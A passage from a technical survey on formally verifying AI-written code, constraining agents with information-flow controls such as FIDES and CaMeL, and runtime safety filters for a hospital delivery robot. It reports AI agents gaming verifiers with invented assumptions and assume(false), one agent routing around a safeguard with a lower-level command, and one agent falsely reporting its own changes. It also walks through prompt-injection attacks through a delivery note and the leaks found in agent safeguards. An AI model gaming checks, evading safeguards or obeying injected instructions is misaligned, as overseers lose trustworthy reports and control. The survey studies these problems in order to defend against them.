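| Five attempts, without reasoning or tools | 24.6% |
| Up to 10 model calls, with reasoning, library search and earlier attempts in view | 60.3% |
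| Up to 50 model calls, otherwise the same | 95.0% |

In the original evaluation, GPT-5 solved 22.5 per cent of the same problems with a setup close to the one in the first row, so the newer model by itself made little difference. Most of the gain came from extra computation per answer and a search tool for Lean's library of existing theorems. Extra attempts help so much here because the checker identifies the one that works. Without the checker, an engineer with 50 programs would have to find out which, if any, was correct.

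Ten calls per problem cost only about $65 for the whole set, or roughly 25 cents per solved problem, assuming list prices and ideal reuse of earlier text. Allowing 50 calls only doubled the average number of tokens, because the agent stops as soon as Lean accepts a proof. Smaller models gained less, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 57.0 per cent after 50 calls.

Some of the hardest problems concern arithmetic on the very large numbers used in cryptography. GPT-5.4 solved only 20 of these 62 problems within 20 calls, but 42 within 30. Yao suspected that the agent stuck to its first strategy for too long, and designed a tree search to prevent this. A parent agent gives several subagents different strategies and up to five turns each. The subagents report what they tried and what blocked them, and the parent then chooses an unfinished proof to build on or goes back to an earlier one.

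With GPT-5.4 and the same budget of 50 calls, this search solved only 67.8 per cent. Yao then tried a version that branches from a subagent's entire conversation instead of its unfinished proof. This version solved more problems of medium difficulty than the plain loop and used fewer tokens, but the plain loop did better on the hardest problems, where a long uninterrupted attempt helped most.

These results show that a good model can now prove most small functions correct when someone supplies the specification. Yao considers the benchmark nearly exhausted and calls for harder problems from modern code. The robot's controller would be such a problem, because its functions share data and depend on timing, and most of them have no written specification.

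### Verifying Python by translation

Most developers use languages that have no such verifier. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) proposes having an AI agent translate a Python program and its specification into Dafny, then search for a proof there. Dafny's verifier checks the proof, but nothing proves that the Dafny program matches the Python one.

Lahiri gave an agent 103 correct programs and 103 buggy ones and let it use Dafny however it liked. The agent "proved" 98 per cent of the programs in each group. In 57 per cent of the false proofs it had rewritten the code, in 35 per cent it had restated the goal using functions it had invented, and in the other 8 per cent it had added an assumption.

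Lahiri's method divides the work into stages to prevent this. The agent first describes the Python library functions and the preconditions without seeing the property it will have to prove. It then translates the program, quoting the original Python line beside each translated one. The method freezes all of this before the proof search begins, so the agent can add only invariants and other proof steps. Because a failed proof doesn't count as evidence of a bug, the agent can report one only by describing a set of inputs and proving that the program violates the specification on all of them.

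With GPT-5.6 Sol, the method reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 118 of those verdicts (92 per cent) were right. When Lahiri simply asked a language model whether each program was correct, the model always answered and was right 72 per cent of the time.

The 92 per cent figure depends on half the programs being buggy. The method proved 72 of the correct programs and 5 of the buggy ones, and reported bugs in 47 of the buggy programs and 6 of the correct ones. If only one program in ten were buggy and these rates stayed the same, more than 99 per cent of its proofs would be right, but more than half of its bug reports would be false alarms.

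The programs were also short, with a median of seven lines, and the method struggled with programs that imported libraries. Most mistakes came from assumptions that the documentation left unstated. In two cases the agent assumed that a list contained only whole numbers, which excluded the fractions that triggered the bug. Another program was supposed to find the largest element of a list but added 1 to it. When the agent wrote a Dafny definition of Python's `max`, it copied the program's loop, including the error, so the buggy program matched its specification. Weaker models did much worse. GPT-5-mini proved 56 correct programs but also 38 buggy ones.

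Lahiri is aiming for around 99.99 per cent accuracy. For now the method is useful for finding suspicious code and making assumptions visible, but its proofs are too unreliable to be the main evidence that a robot's brakes work.

### Does verification now pay for itself?

Hickey (2026) argues in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* that verification speeds up development, because a proof checker allows one person to safely direct agents that write code faster than anyone can read it.

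Hickey's evidence is a five-week project in which he directed five AI agents using consumer subscriptions. They produced more than 320,000 lines of mathematics in Lean, a compiler, a small operating system and a processor design that he submitted for manufacture. No person reviewed the proofs. For each task, the agents returned the code, a specification, a proof, tests and a simpler restatement of the specification. Lean checked that the specification implied the restatement, so the restatement Hickey read could be weaker than what the agents had proved, but not stronger.

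The output is impressive, but the economic evidence is weak. Hickey had no comparison project without verification, so he can't show that verification made the work faster. He metered the agents' tokens only for the last 4.86 days, after they had proved all the main theorems. He spent 37 hours and 21 minutes working with them in that period, or more than seven and a half hours a day. He also tried to measure the extra cost of verification, but one run changed the ratio by a factor of 52, and another result fell within a range he had ruled out, 10 to 100 times. He withdrew the figure the same day.

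The proofs cover only part of the processor. In the version he analysed, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, which store one bit each, came from designs that Lean had checked, and agents wrote the other 614 directly. Solvers outside Lean checked some of the later steps. The manufacturer expects to deliver the chip in May 2027, so nobody has tested it yet.

Hickey is also a specialist who spent years building proof systems. His project shows that an expert can now direct a great deal of verified work in a few weeks. A robotics company without such an expert may take much longer to write and review specifications, and the study does not estimate how much longer.

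### How a "verified" label misleads

An agent can get `Largest` past the verifier more easily with Dafny's `assume` command than with a proof. The command makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. If the agent writes `assume false` at the start of the function, any statement follows from it, and the verifier accepts code that always returns 20. Lean's `sorry` similarly marks a gap in a proof. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites a research system whose model learned to use `assume(false)` this way, and another that rejected 12 per cent of its candidate proofs as unsafe.

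A weak specification can have the same effect without any forbidden command. If the postcondition of `Largest` required only that no reading exceed m, a function that returned the highest reading plus 100 would pass, and the robot would never move. If it required only that m be one of the readings, the function could return the first one, 41, while a motor was at 72. If the precondition were impossible, such as requiring a list of negative length, any code would pass because there would be no inputs to check.

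The solver can also be wrong. Verus accepts a program when z3, a widely used SMT solver, reports that no counterexample exists. Philipp found errors in z3 and four other solvers. In one case, z3 had to find a set drawn from 0, 1, 2 and 3 that contains 0 and has four elements after being combined with itself. The set of all four numbers works, but z3 reported that no such set exists. Verus doesn't produce queries of that kind, but a similar error elsewhere in z3 could make Verus accept a false claim as verified.

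Even a correct solver can receive the wrong problem. Philipp knows of three bugs in the part of Verus that translates Rust programs, each of which allows an ordinary program to pass with a false postcondition. The solver Sundance had a related bug. It received the condition x = 1, an instruction to withdraw it, and then the condition x = 2, but it ignored the withdrawal and reported a contradiction. A verified checker accepted its proof, which correctly showed that x cannot be both 1 and 2, even though the first condition no longer applied. A compiler can also introduce an error after verification, and Donaldson notes that neither code review nor the proof would reveal it.

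### Trusting neither the agents nor the solver

Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, built a system to remove as many of these weaknesses as possible. He borrowed the term "zero trust" from network security, where it means that no component gets access merely because of its location in the network. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but read none of the code.

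The agents built programs that check solvers' certificates. Suppose x and y can each be true or false, and a solver reports that these four conditions contradict one another:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Its certificate adds two steps and lists the conditions each step uses. Step 5 is "x" and uses conditions 1 and 2. If x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true and condition 2 would require it to be false. Step 6 is "contradiction" and uses step 5 and conditions 3 and 4. Since x is true, condition 3 requires y to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false. The checker only has to follow these references and never searches, so it can be small enough to verify.

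Philipp added safeguards against the agents. Once reviewers had approved a specification, software froze it, so the agents working from it could report a problem but not edit the file. For most types of certificate, separate agents wrote two checkers, one in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. Every component had a trust manifest listing its trusted base, including any unproved assumptions. A tool rejected any component whose manifest and code didn't match on an assumption. A separate agent repeated all tests from a clean copy, because an agent's report about its own work didn't count as evidence.

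This leaves a circular dependency, because Verus verified the Rust checkers and Verus relies on z3. To break it, Philipp had z3 extended to write certificates and ran the checkers on every answer that Verus had received from z3 while verifying them. Together with 17 smaller example packages, this came to 3,726 queries. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a separate checker for arithmetic on individual bits accepted the other 16. Another tool confirmed for each query that the last step of Verus's translation was correct. All this took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus had originally needed.

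The system scored 3,726 out of 3,726 on the code it was built for, so the score doesn't show that it can certify every Rust program. Philipp had written nine of the example packages for an earlier tutorial, and an agent had written the other eight to explore Verus's features before the certificate format existed. Earlier translation steps remain unverified, including those with the three known bugs.

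The tool that checks the translation had also been wrong at first. Four of six independent reviews of its specification found serious errors, although the tool had reported complete success every time. The agents' own tests had all passed too, but in the worst case two programs read a specially constructed name differently, and a false claim was both certified and validated.

People still had to review about 5,100 lines of specifications, compared with the nearly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. Reviewing so much less makes a mistake in the specifications more serious.

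### Six leaks

Philipp then tested the system with planted defects to see which ones would get through. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate. But the ordinary scripts and rules around them, which agents had also written, leaked in six places:

| What got through | Why |
|---|---|
| A change to a frozen specification | The protection blocked editing tools but not shell commands |
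| `assume(false)` in an included file | The scanner skipped files with that extension |
| A command to skip verification, split over two lines | The scanner read one line at a time |
| Tests that could never fail | No tool looked for them |
| Code without a translation check | Agents ran the check because of their instructions, but nothing required it |
| "VERIFIED" printed for a rejected proof | Nobody had verified the code that prints the result |

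After the agents fixed all six leaks, the system stopped every planted defect, but the agents had written the fixes with those defects in mind. The first fix for the false "VERIFIED" message missed two variations that an outside reviewer thought of. The safeguards also run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent could still use an unguarded program to alter a protected file.

The agents sometimes worked around the rules without being told to attack. When a safeguard stopped the coordinating agent from deleting an old branch of the code, it tried a lower-level command that the safeguard didn't cover, but other software stopped it. In an earlier trial, which did ask agents to attack, one agent changed the code that prints the result and then reported that it had created nothing.

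A proof of correctness cannot rule out a backdoor that the specification allows. The specification for one of the checkers requires only that every certificate the checker accepts be valid. A checker could meet this specification and still secretly reject valid certificates on certain days or copy its input to an outsider.

The study has other weaknesses. The coordinating agent, itself part of the system, designed most of the attacks, and Philipp describes only one run of the project. Nearly all the agents used the same model, so the reviewing agents may have missed the same things as the agents they reviewed. Still, the pattern of failures suggests that an attacker, or an agent under pressure to finish, is more likely to succeed by changing what gets checked or reported than by fooling a verified checker.

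### What to check before accepting a proof

Suppose an agent gives the robot's builder a controller with a report that Dafny has verified it. Before accepting it, a reviewer should:

1. Read the contract and every definition it uses, before looking at the proof. At least one realistic input should satisfy the precondition, and the postcondition should reject outputs that are clearly wrong.
2. Make sure that the specification is still the version that people approved.
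3. Look for assumptions in everything the verifier reads, including imported files. Each `assume`, axiom or unverified function needs a written reason. In Lean, the reviewer can list the axioms behind each theorem.
4. Introduce bugs on purpose. If `Largest` still passes after someone changes `>` to `<`, something is wrong. In Philipp's project, 96 of 492 altered programs still passed. Some of the changes were harmless, but others exposed behaviour that the specification didn't cover, including the code that printed the verdict.
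5. Run the verification again from a clean copy, on a computer the agent can't change, and use a second checker if one exists.
6. Make sure that the verified program is the one the robot will run. If an agent translated it from another language, someone has to compare the two versions, and the compiler belongs on the list of trusted components.
7. Check the assumptions against the actual robot. `Largest` needs at least one reading, so the builder has to decide what happens when every sensor is disconnected. And if the sensor on a hot motor is stuck at 20 °C, the function will correctly return the largest number in the list while the motor overheats.

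## Limiting what an agent can do with types, information flow and permissions

Engineers can't prove that the robot's planner is correct, as they can for its controller, but the planner can't open a drawer by itself. It only outputs text, which ordinary software reads and acts on. If that software blocks every action outside certain limits, those limits hold whatever the planner outputs.

This matters most when someone tries to manipulate the planner. In a prompt injection, an agent obeys an instruction hidden in text it was only supposed to read, such as a web page or a delivery note. Determined attackers have defeated defences that rely only on the model's behaviour. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that banking and medicine need guarantees that don't depend on chance.

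### Blocking invalid output as the model writes

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. In constrained generation, the software checks, before accepting a token, whether the text with that token added could still be completed into valid output. If it couldn't, the software sets the token's probability to zero and picks again.

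Suppose the robot works on a ward with beds 1 to 24, and its planner has written `deliver(insulin, bed` so far. For the bed number, the planner gives "12" a probability of 0.6, "31" 0.3 and "7" 0.1. The check rules out 31, which raises the probabilities of 12 and 7 to 0.86 and 0.14. The finished plan will name a real bed, but it may be the wrong one.

A grammar is enough for a format this simple, but in program code most mistakes concern types, which record whether a value is a number, a piece of text or something else. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in TypeScript. A program has stored a number in `num`, and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` needs text, so closing the bracket here would be grammatical but wrong. Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B made this mistake. The paper's type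 checker searched for a chain of operations leading from a number to text, and steered the model to `num.toString()`, which turns the number into text. An ordinary compiler can't do this because it checks only finished programs.

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of short programming problems. When the models wrote programs from scratch, type constraints cut the number that failed to compile by 75 per cent on one set and 56 per cent on the other. Perfect grammar checking would have cut it by 9 and 5 per cent. Some errors remained because a model that was prevented from using its preferred token sometimes kept writing until time ran out. With type constraints, the typical program took 39 to 52 per cent longer to generate.

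The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by only 3.5 per cent in relative terms. For one model, it rose from 68.9 to 71.1 per cent. In one case the checker forced a model to add a missing return value. The model added `return 1`, which was correct, but `return 2` would also have compiled. Scaling also reduces compilation errors. On one problem set, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 produced 103 programs that failed to compile, and the 27-billion-parameter version produced 15.

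### Labelling data by its origin

The robot sometimes needs to open the drug store, so the builder can't leave that step out of the planner's format. But `unlock(drug_store)` is valid whether a nurse asked for it or a stranger wrote it on a delivery note. Information-flow control distinguishes the two cases by labelling data by its source.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the software combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind, so combining trusted and untrusted text produces untrusted text. If a nurse and a pharmacist may read one document, and the nurse and a porter may read another, only the nurse may read a summary of both. Nobody can tell which parts of a model's input influenced its answer,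 so the answer gets the combined label of everything the model has read.

Before each tool call, a program checks rules such as these:

- **Consequential actions:** the robot may unlock a door or drawer only if both the decision to do so and the details, such as which door, are trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** the robot may send data only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

### An instruction on a delivery note

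Suppose a nurse types "Read the note on the parcel at the pharmacy hatch and take the parcel to the bed it names." Anyone who handled the parcel could have written on the note, so the builder has labelled such notes untrusted. One line of this note tells the robot to open the drug store. If the planner reads the note itself, the labels change as follows:

| Event | Label of the planner's context | Outcome |
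|---|---|---|
| The nurse's request arrives | Trusted | – |
| The planner calls `read_note()` | Trusted | Allowed |
| The note's text arrives | Untrusted | – |
| The planner obeys the note and calls `unlock(drug_store)` | Untrusted | Blocked by the rule on consequential actions |
| The planner calls `deliver(parcel, 12)` | Untrusted | Also blocked, if deliveries count as consequential |

The drug store stays locked, but the parcel stays at the hatch.

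FIDES avoids this by storing the note in a variable and giving the planner only the variable's name, `note_1`. The planner can call a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, to find the bed number in `note_1`. The answer goes into another variable, `bed_1`, and the planner calls `deliver(parcel, bed_1)`. The decision to deliver is trusted because the note never entered the planner's context, but the bed number is still untrusted. The builder can allow an untrusted bed number for deliveries while keeping the strict rule for unlocking. The note may manipulate the quarantined model's output, but the software accepts only a bed number from that model. If the planner opens `note_1` anyway, its context becomes untrusted and the rule blocks any attempt to unlock the drug store.

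Sometimes the planner has to learn something from the note, such as whether the parcel needs a refrigerator, before it can choose the next step. The quarantined model can answer yes or no, and the rules can let the planner see the answer, because a single bit can't carry an instruction. The writer of the note still controls that bit, so the next step needs to be harmless whichever answer the planner gets.

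CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes the plan earlier. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model sees the nurse's request but not the note, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
note = read_note()
bed = ask_quarantined("Which bed?", note, BedNumber)
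deliver("parcel", bed)
```

An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and applies the hospital's policy before every tool call. The note can't add an unlocking step to a plan that already exists. If the nurse had asked the robot to open "the store named on the note", the plan would include `unlock(store)`. The rule on consequential actions would block that call because the store's name, unlike the decision to unlock it, would be untrusted.

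### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test these defences on the benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks take place in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace. In an attack, someone plants an instruction in data that the agent reads during a task. Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent that reads everything directly, using GPT-4o for both:

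| Agent | Rules enforced? | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic | Yes | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES | No | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The completion rates come from runs without attacks. Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent completed 84 per cent of tasks without rules and 42 per cent with them, while FIDES with rules completed 50 per cent. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, used the variables better and increased FIDES's lead over the basic agent with rules from 8 points to 16.

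The counts of zero successful attacks are less impressive than they look. AgentDojo doesn't label data as trusted or untrusted, so Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a hospital doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. They also excluded successful attacks that they judged harmless or wrongly scored, including three against FIDES with its rules on.

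CaMeL also fails to complete many tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 67 per cent of runs with GPT-5.2 and 71 per cent with MiMo-v2.5 when its policies were off, but only 37.5 per cent with either model when they were on. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on all 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. It completed 49, its policies blocked 26, and its plan didn't achieve what the user wanted in the other 22.

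In the banking test, 5 of the 622 completed attack runs succeeded with CaMeL's policies off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Most of the protection therefore came from writing the plan before reading any untrusted data. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that a sensible plan for the task would never use. A builder can therefore have the planner write every plan in advance and reserve the strictest rules for actions such as opening the drug store. Losing half the linen deliveries to stop an attack that succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time would make little sense, but a similar loss may be acceptable for the drug store.

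Many of the lost banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which is also what an attacker wants. Garby and colleagues handle this with "endorsement", which lets a plan use a particular untrusted value for a particular purpose. The planner must write the endorsement before the agent reads any untrusted data. Their agent, Randori, completed 75 per cent of the banking runs with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. However, it enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and with 16 banking tasks the margin of error on the completion rate is about 20 percentage points.

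In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The delivery robot has the same weakness. If someone changes "bed 12" to "bed 14" on the note, the robot takes the parcel to bed 14 without breaking a rule. To prevent this, the robot could look up the parcel's number in the pharmacy's records, which the writer of the note can't change.

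*AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple. A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks and, according to *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties. Real delivery notes also contain helpful instructions, such as "keep refrigerated", and a robot that ignores everything on the note will fail to follow them.

### Flaws in the enforcing code

Label tracking is difficult to program correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL gives a variable a stricter label only if the program changes it. Suppose the robot's light is green, and a plan turns it amber if a patient's confidential record shows an infection. CaMeL would label the amber light confidential. But if the patient has no infection, the light stays green and keeps its public label, although anyone who knows the plan can tell that the patient isn't infected.

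CaMeL also retries failed plans using code outside the part that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks a plan can depend on secret data, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret one bit at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and has the same problem with unchanged variables. It also lets untrusted data decide which branch of a plan runs. If the robot's plan skipped an identity check for urgent parcels, anyone who could write "urgent" on the note could make the robot skip the check.

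Garby and colleagues address such flaws with a small programming language for agents, whose interpreter they wrote and verified in Lean. They proved that if two runs start out differing only in their secrets, each possible public result is equally likely in both runs. The theorem doesn't cover what an observer could learn from a run that never finishes. It applies to every program in the language, including those a model writes during a run, and endorsing untrusted data can't weaken the protection of secrets. That protection still depends on the developer labelling data sources correctly and putting checks on the right tools.

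*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) relies on an existing compiler to check what an agent does. The agent writes its actions as code in Scala, and the types record which permissions each piece of code can use, such as access to a file or the network. Confidential data arrives in a wrapper, and the agent can process the contents only with functions that have no permissions. The robot's planner could count the insulin doses in a patient's record, for example, but the count would stay in the wrapper. If the planner wrote code to copy the patient's name into an ordinary file, the compiler would reject the code before it ran.

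This protection holds even if the model is malicious. The trusted base is the compiler, the software that runs the code, the library that provides the permissions and any local model that processes confidential text. Programmers can also mark parts of the library as safe without a check, and a mistake there would undermine the guarantee. Garby and colleagues report that the system resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks on AgentDojo, and attribute the exception to the benchmark's scoring.

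### Rules about the order of actions

CaMeL checks each tool call separately, but some of the hospital's rules concern a whole trip. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, lets developers write such rules in temporal logic and checks the plan before the robot moves. The rules for the medicine drawer might be

AG (unlock → approval requested earlier)

AG (unlock → AF lock)

where A means "on every path through the plan", and G and F mean "always" and "eventually" as before. Suppose the plan unlocks the drawer at bed 12 and locks it again only if the nurse confirms that the patient has the medicine. A program called a model checker finds the path on which the nurse doesn't confirm and the drawer stays open. The planner receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the plan. Without this check, the mistake might not appear until the robot was beside the bed.

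Facts that emerge only during the trip must still be checked then. CaMeLoT can prove that the plan includes a request for approval before unlocking, but not that the nurse will grant it. It could fully reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo. It also simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

In a security operations centre scenario, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that Nikolaou and colleagues had written, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen most of the test's rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the result shows that CaMeLoT can catch violations that CaMeL misses, but not how often unsafe plans occur in practice.

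### Checking a change to a policy with a solver

A permission policy is a set of machine-checked rules that determine which actions an agent may take. Hospitals change such policies often, and AI agents increasingly write the changes. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an agent may write a policy that fits the existing tests but is badly wrong in use. Google therefore released a tool that uses the Z3 solver to prove properties of rules written in Google's Common Expression Language.

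Suppose the robot's old policy allows it to unlock the medicine drawer if the nurse has approved and the robot is at the right bed. An AI agent rewrites this as "refuse if the nurse has not approved and the robot is not at the right bed". The two versions sound alike, and both pass two obvious tests by allowing an approved unlocking at the right bed and refusing an unapproved one in the corridor.

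To test whether the change grants anything new, an engineer uses the solver to look for a request r that the new policy allows and the old one refuses:

new(r) ∧ ¬old(r)

In logical form, the old policy is "approved and at the bed", and the new one is "approved or at the bed". The solver finds a request that only the new policy allows, in which the robot is at the right bed but the nurse hasn't approved. If no such request existed, the change would grant nothing new. The engineer can also search for requests that only the old policy allows, to check whether the change would stop the robot from doing any of its present work.

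A person could check this small example by hand, but real policies also compare names, times and file paths.

When a policy change is meant to grant a new permission, such as access to the linen cupboard, the engineer can search for requests that the new policy allows but that break a fixed rule, such as "no medicine without approval". NVIDIA offers a policy prover of this kind with OpenShell, its software for running agents. The prover takes into account permissions from outside services as well as those in the policy. This matters because a policy can look strict while an account the agent uses has much wider access.

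Z3 can make mistakes, so when it reports that a change grants no new permissions, a hospital should ask for a proof certificate. Even a correct proof doesn't cover a master key that nobody included in the model.

A correct policy also has to be out of the agent's reach, which Philipp's safeguards were not. NVIDIA says its OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and enforces the policy from outside it. OpenShell's supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write to it, and supplies the real passwords only after a request passes the checks. These are the vendor's claims, so a buyer would need to test them. If OpenShell works as described, it would also limit a planner that exceeds its authorised scope even when no attacker is involved.

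### Actions that carry their own proof

Sometimes the device that carries out an action belongs to someone else. For example, a supplier may own the hospital's drug store and have no reason to trust the robot's software. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes attaching to each action a proof that the action meets an agreed policy.

The method first turns the policy into arithmetic in which 0 means "true" and any positive number means "false". "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the policy requires the nurse to have approved (a = 1) and the requested drawer d to be the approved drawer n. It becomes

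(a − 1)² + (d − n)² = 0

If the nurse approved drawer 3 and the planner requests drawer 4, the sum is 0 + 1 = 1, so the request breaks the policy. When the sum is 0, a cryptographic method can produce a short proof that it is. The drug store can check this proof without rerunning the robot's software and, with some methods, without seeing private details such as the patient's name.

Gabbay presents this as a proposal and points out that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is the right one. It also can't show that the numbers are correct. If another program wrongly records that the nurse approved drawer 4, the robot can produce a valid certificate for opening it.

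### Harm that the rules allow

An agent can do damage with the permissions it needs for its work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where a manipulated agent can send out confidential data in a message that looks normal. Confidentiality labels can block this leak, but they don't help when the agent does the wrong thing with trusted data. For example, if the planner misreads a nurse's request and takes insulin to bed 21 instead of bed 12, all the data is labeled trusted and the action breaks no rule.

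FIDES also leaves a gap in the text that the robot shows to people, because it normally treats replies to the user as harmless and doesn't check them. A misleading note could cause the quarantined model to omit "keep refrigerated" from its summary, and the nurse might then leave the medicine on a warm shelf. The builder could at least mark such summaries on the screen as coming from an untrusted source.

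A wrong label can defeat all the rules that depend on it. Suppose the hospital labels the pharmacy's database as trusted, but suppliers can type into its comments field. An instruction typed there reaches the planner as trusted text, so the rule that blocked the delivery note doesn't apply to it. To prevent this, the hospital would have to label each field separately and review the labels whenever someone new gets access to the database.

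The builder could recover some of the lost tasks by sending blocked actions to the nurse for approval, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue. None of these rules controls how the robot drives, so it can still hit someone while making a permitted delivery to bed 12.

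## Keeping robots within safe limits while they run

The builder can put a small program between the robot's driving software and its wheels to keep the robot from hitting someone on a permitted delivery. Many times a second, this program calculates whether the robot can still stop in time, and it brakes before that becomes impossible. The program can be short enough to verify, even though the planner and the detector are not.

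Runtime assurance keeps a robot within safe limits while it runs. Most versions follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. In this design, an advanced controller normally drives the robot and performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. A second controller does something simpler, such as stopping the robot, and engineers have verified that it works. A monitor tracks the robot's state and switches to the second controller while that controller still has time to act.

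The US Air Force has flown a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. The untrusted controller is the pilot, whose actions nobody can prove safe in advance. Pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When it is almost too late to pull up, the system rolls the wings level, climbs and then returns control to the pilot. It waits this long because pilots would turn off a system that kept interrupting them.

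### When to take over

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) present *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, and prove that its switching rule is safe. The monitor checks at a fixed interval, Δ, whether any command the advanced controller might give could take the robot out of its safe states within 2Δ. If so, the monitor switches to the safe controller.

Suppose Δ is 0.1 seconds. At time 0, the monitor confirms that the robot will stay safe until at least 0.2 seconds, whatever the advanced controller does. At 0.1 seconds, it can't confirm that the robot will stay safe until 0.3 seconds, so it switches to the safe controller. The safe controller also runs at least every 0.1 seconds, so it sends its first command by 0.2 seconds, while the robot is still guaranteed to be safe. A monitor that checked only one interval ahead might switch too late.

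The builder must define safe states as those from which the safe controller can prevent harm indefinitely. A robot moving towards a patient at 1.2 metres per second from 10 centimetres away hasn't touched anyone, but it is already in an unsafe state because it can't stop in time.

The proof assumes nothing about the advanced controller except the range of commands it can send. The hospital could therefore replace that controller with a new neural network without repeating the proof, as long as the motors accept the same range of commands. Most earlier systems only switched from the advanced controller to the safe one, but SOTER also switches back once the machine is far enough from danger that any command would be safe for another 2Δ.

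Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone patrolling a simulated city. The obstacles stood still, the software had a map of them, and there was no wind. On one route, the drone took 10 seconds on average with the untrusted controller, which could collide with obstacles, and 24 seconds with the safe controller. It took 14 seconds when SOTER switched between them. The simulations ran for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 kilometres. In 109 cases, a safe controller took control and avoided a possible failure. The untrusted controllers were in charge more than 96 per cent of the time.

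The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. Each time, the monitor had switched to the safe controller, but the computer had not run it in time. The proof depends on the controller running on schedule, which an ordinary operating system doesn't guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they left that for future work. They also flew real drones, but they give these statistics only for the simulation. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) later adapted the framework to the Robot Operating System, which many robot developers use, and tested it on a simulated team of robots.

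Separate hardware can help with the scheduling problem. In June 2026, NVIDIA announced Halos for Robotics, a safety platform (NVIDIA, 2026). According to Computertrends' *Nvidia vyvíjí bezpečnostní systém pro provoz AI robotů*, the platform's computer reserves one processor for safety tasks and can run a supervising system on it, separate from the robot's ordinary control software. Other parts of the platform check for hardware faults and damaged sensor data. Agility Robotics has built Halos into Digit 5, a humanoid robot meant to work near people without barriers. Earlier Digit robots also depended on sensors around their work area. These are the companies' own claims. NVIDIA offers help preparing for third-party certification but does not provide the certificate.

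### A safety filter for the hospital robot

The hospital robot's safe controller can simply brake. Suppose a person is standing still d metres ahead, and the robot is moving at speed v. If it takes τ seconds to react, it travels vτ metres before it starts to slow down, then another v²/2a metres while braking at rate a. With a safety margin of m metres, the robot can stop in time if

vτ + v²/2a + m ≤ d

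Suppose the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the margin is 0.3 metres, and the delay is 0.2 seconds, or two of the monitor's intervals. A person 0.6 metres away then permits at most 0.6 metres per second, because 0.12 + 0.18 + 0.3 = 0.6. In general, the highest permitted speed is

v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2a(d − m))

The robot can drive at its full speed of 1.2 metres per second when the nearest person is at least 1.26 metres away, and must stand still at 0.3 metres.

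A safety filter checks a controller's commands during operation and replaces unsafe ones, without having to take over completely as a Simplex monitor does. If the controller requests 0.9 metres per second when a person is 0.6 metres away, the filter sends 0.6 metres per second to the wheels instead. To show how much protection the stopping condition gives by itself, this example ignores the hospital's existing limit of 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a person, which the filter must also enforce. The hospital's limit is the stricter of the two until the distance falls below about half a metre.

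The condition changes if people move. A person walking towards the robot at w metres per second covers w(τ + v/a) metres before the robot has stopped, so the filter needs

vτ + v²/2a + w(τ + v/a) + m ≤ d

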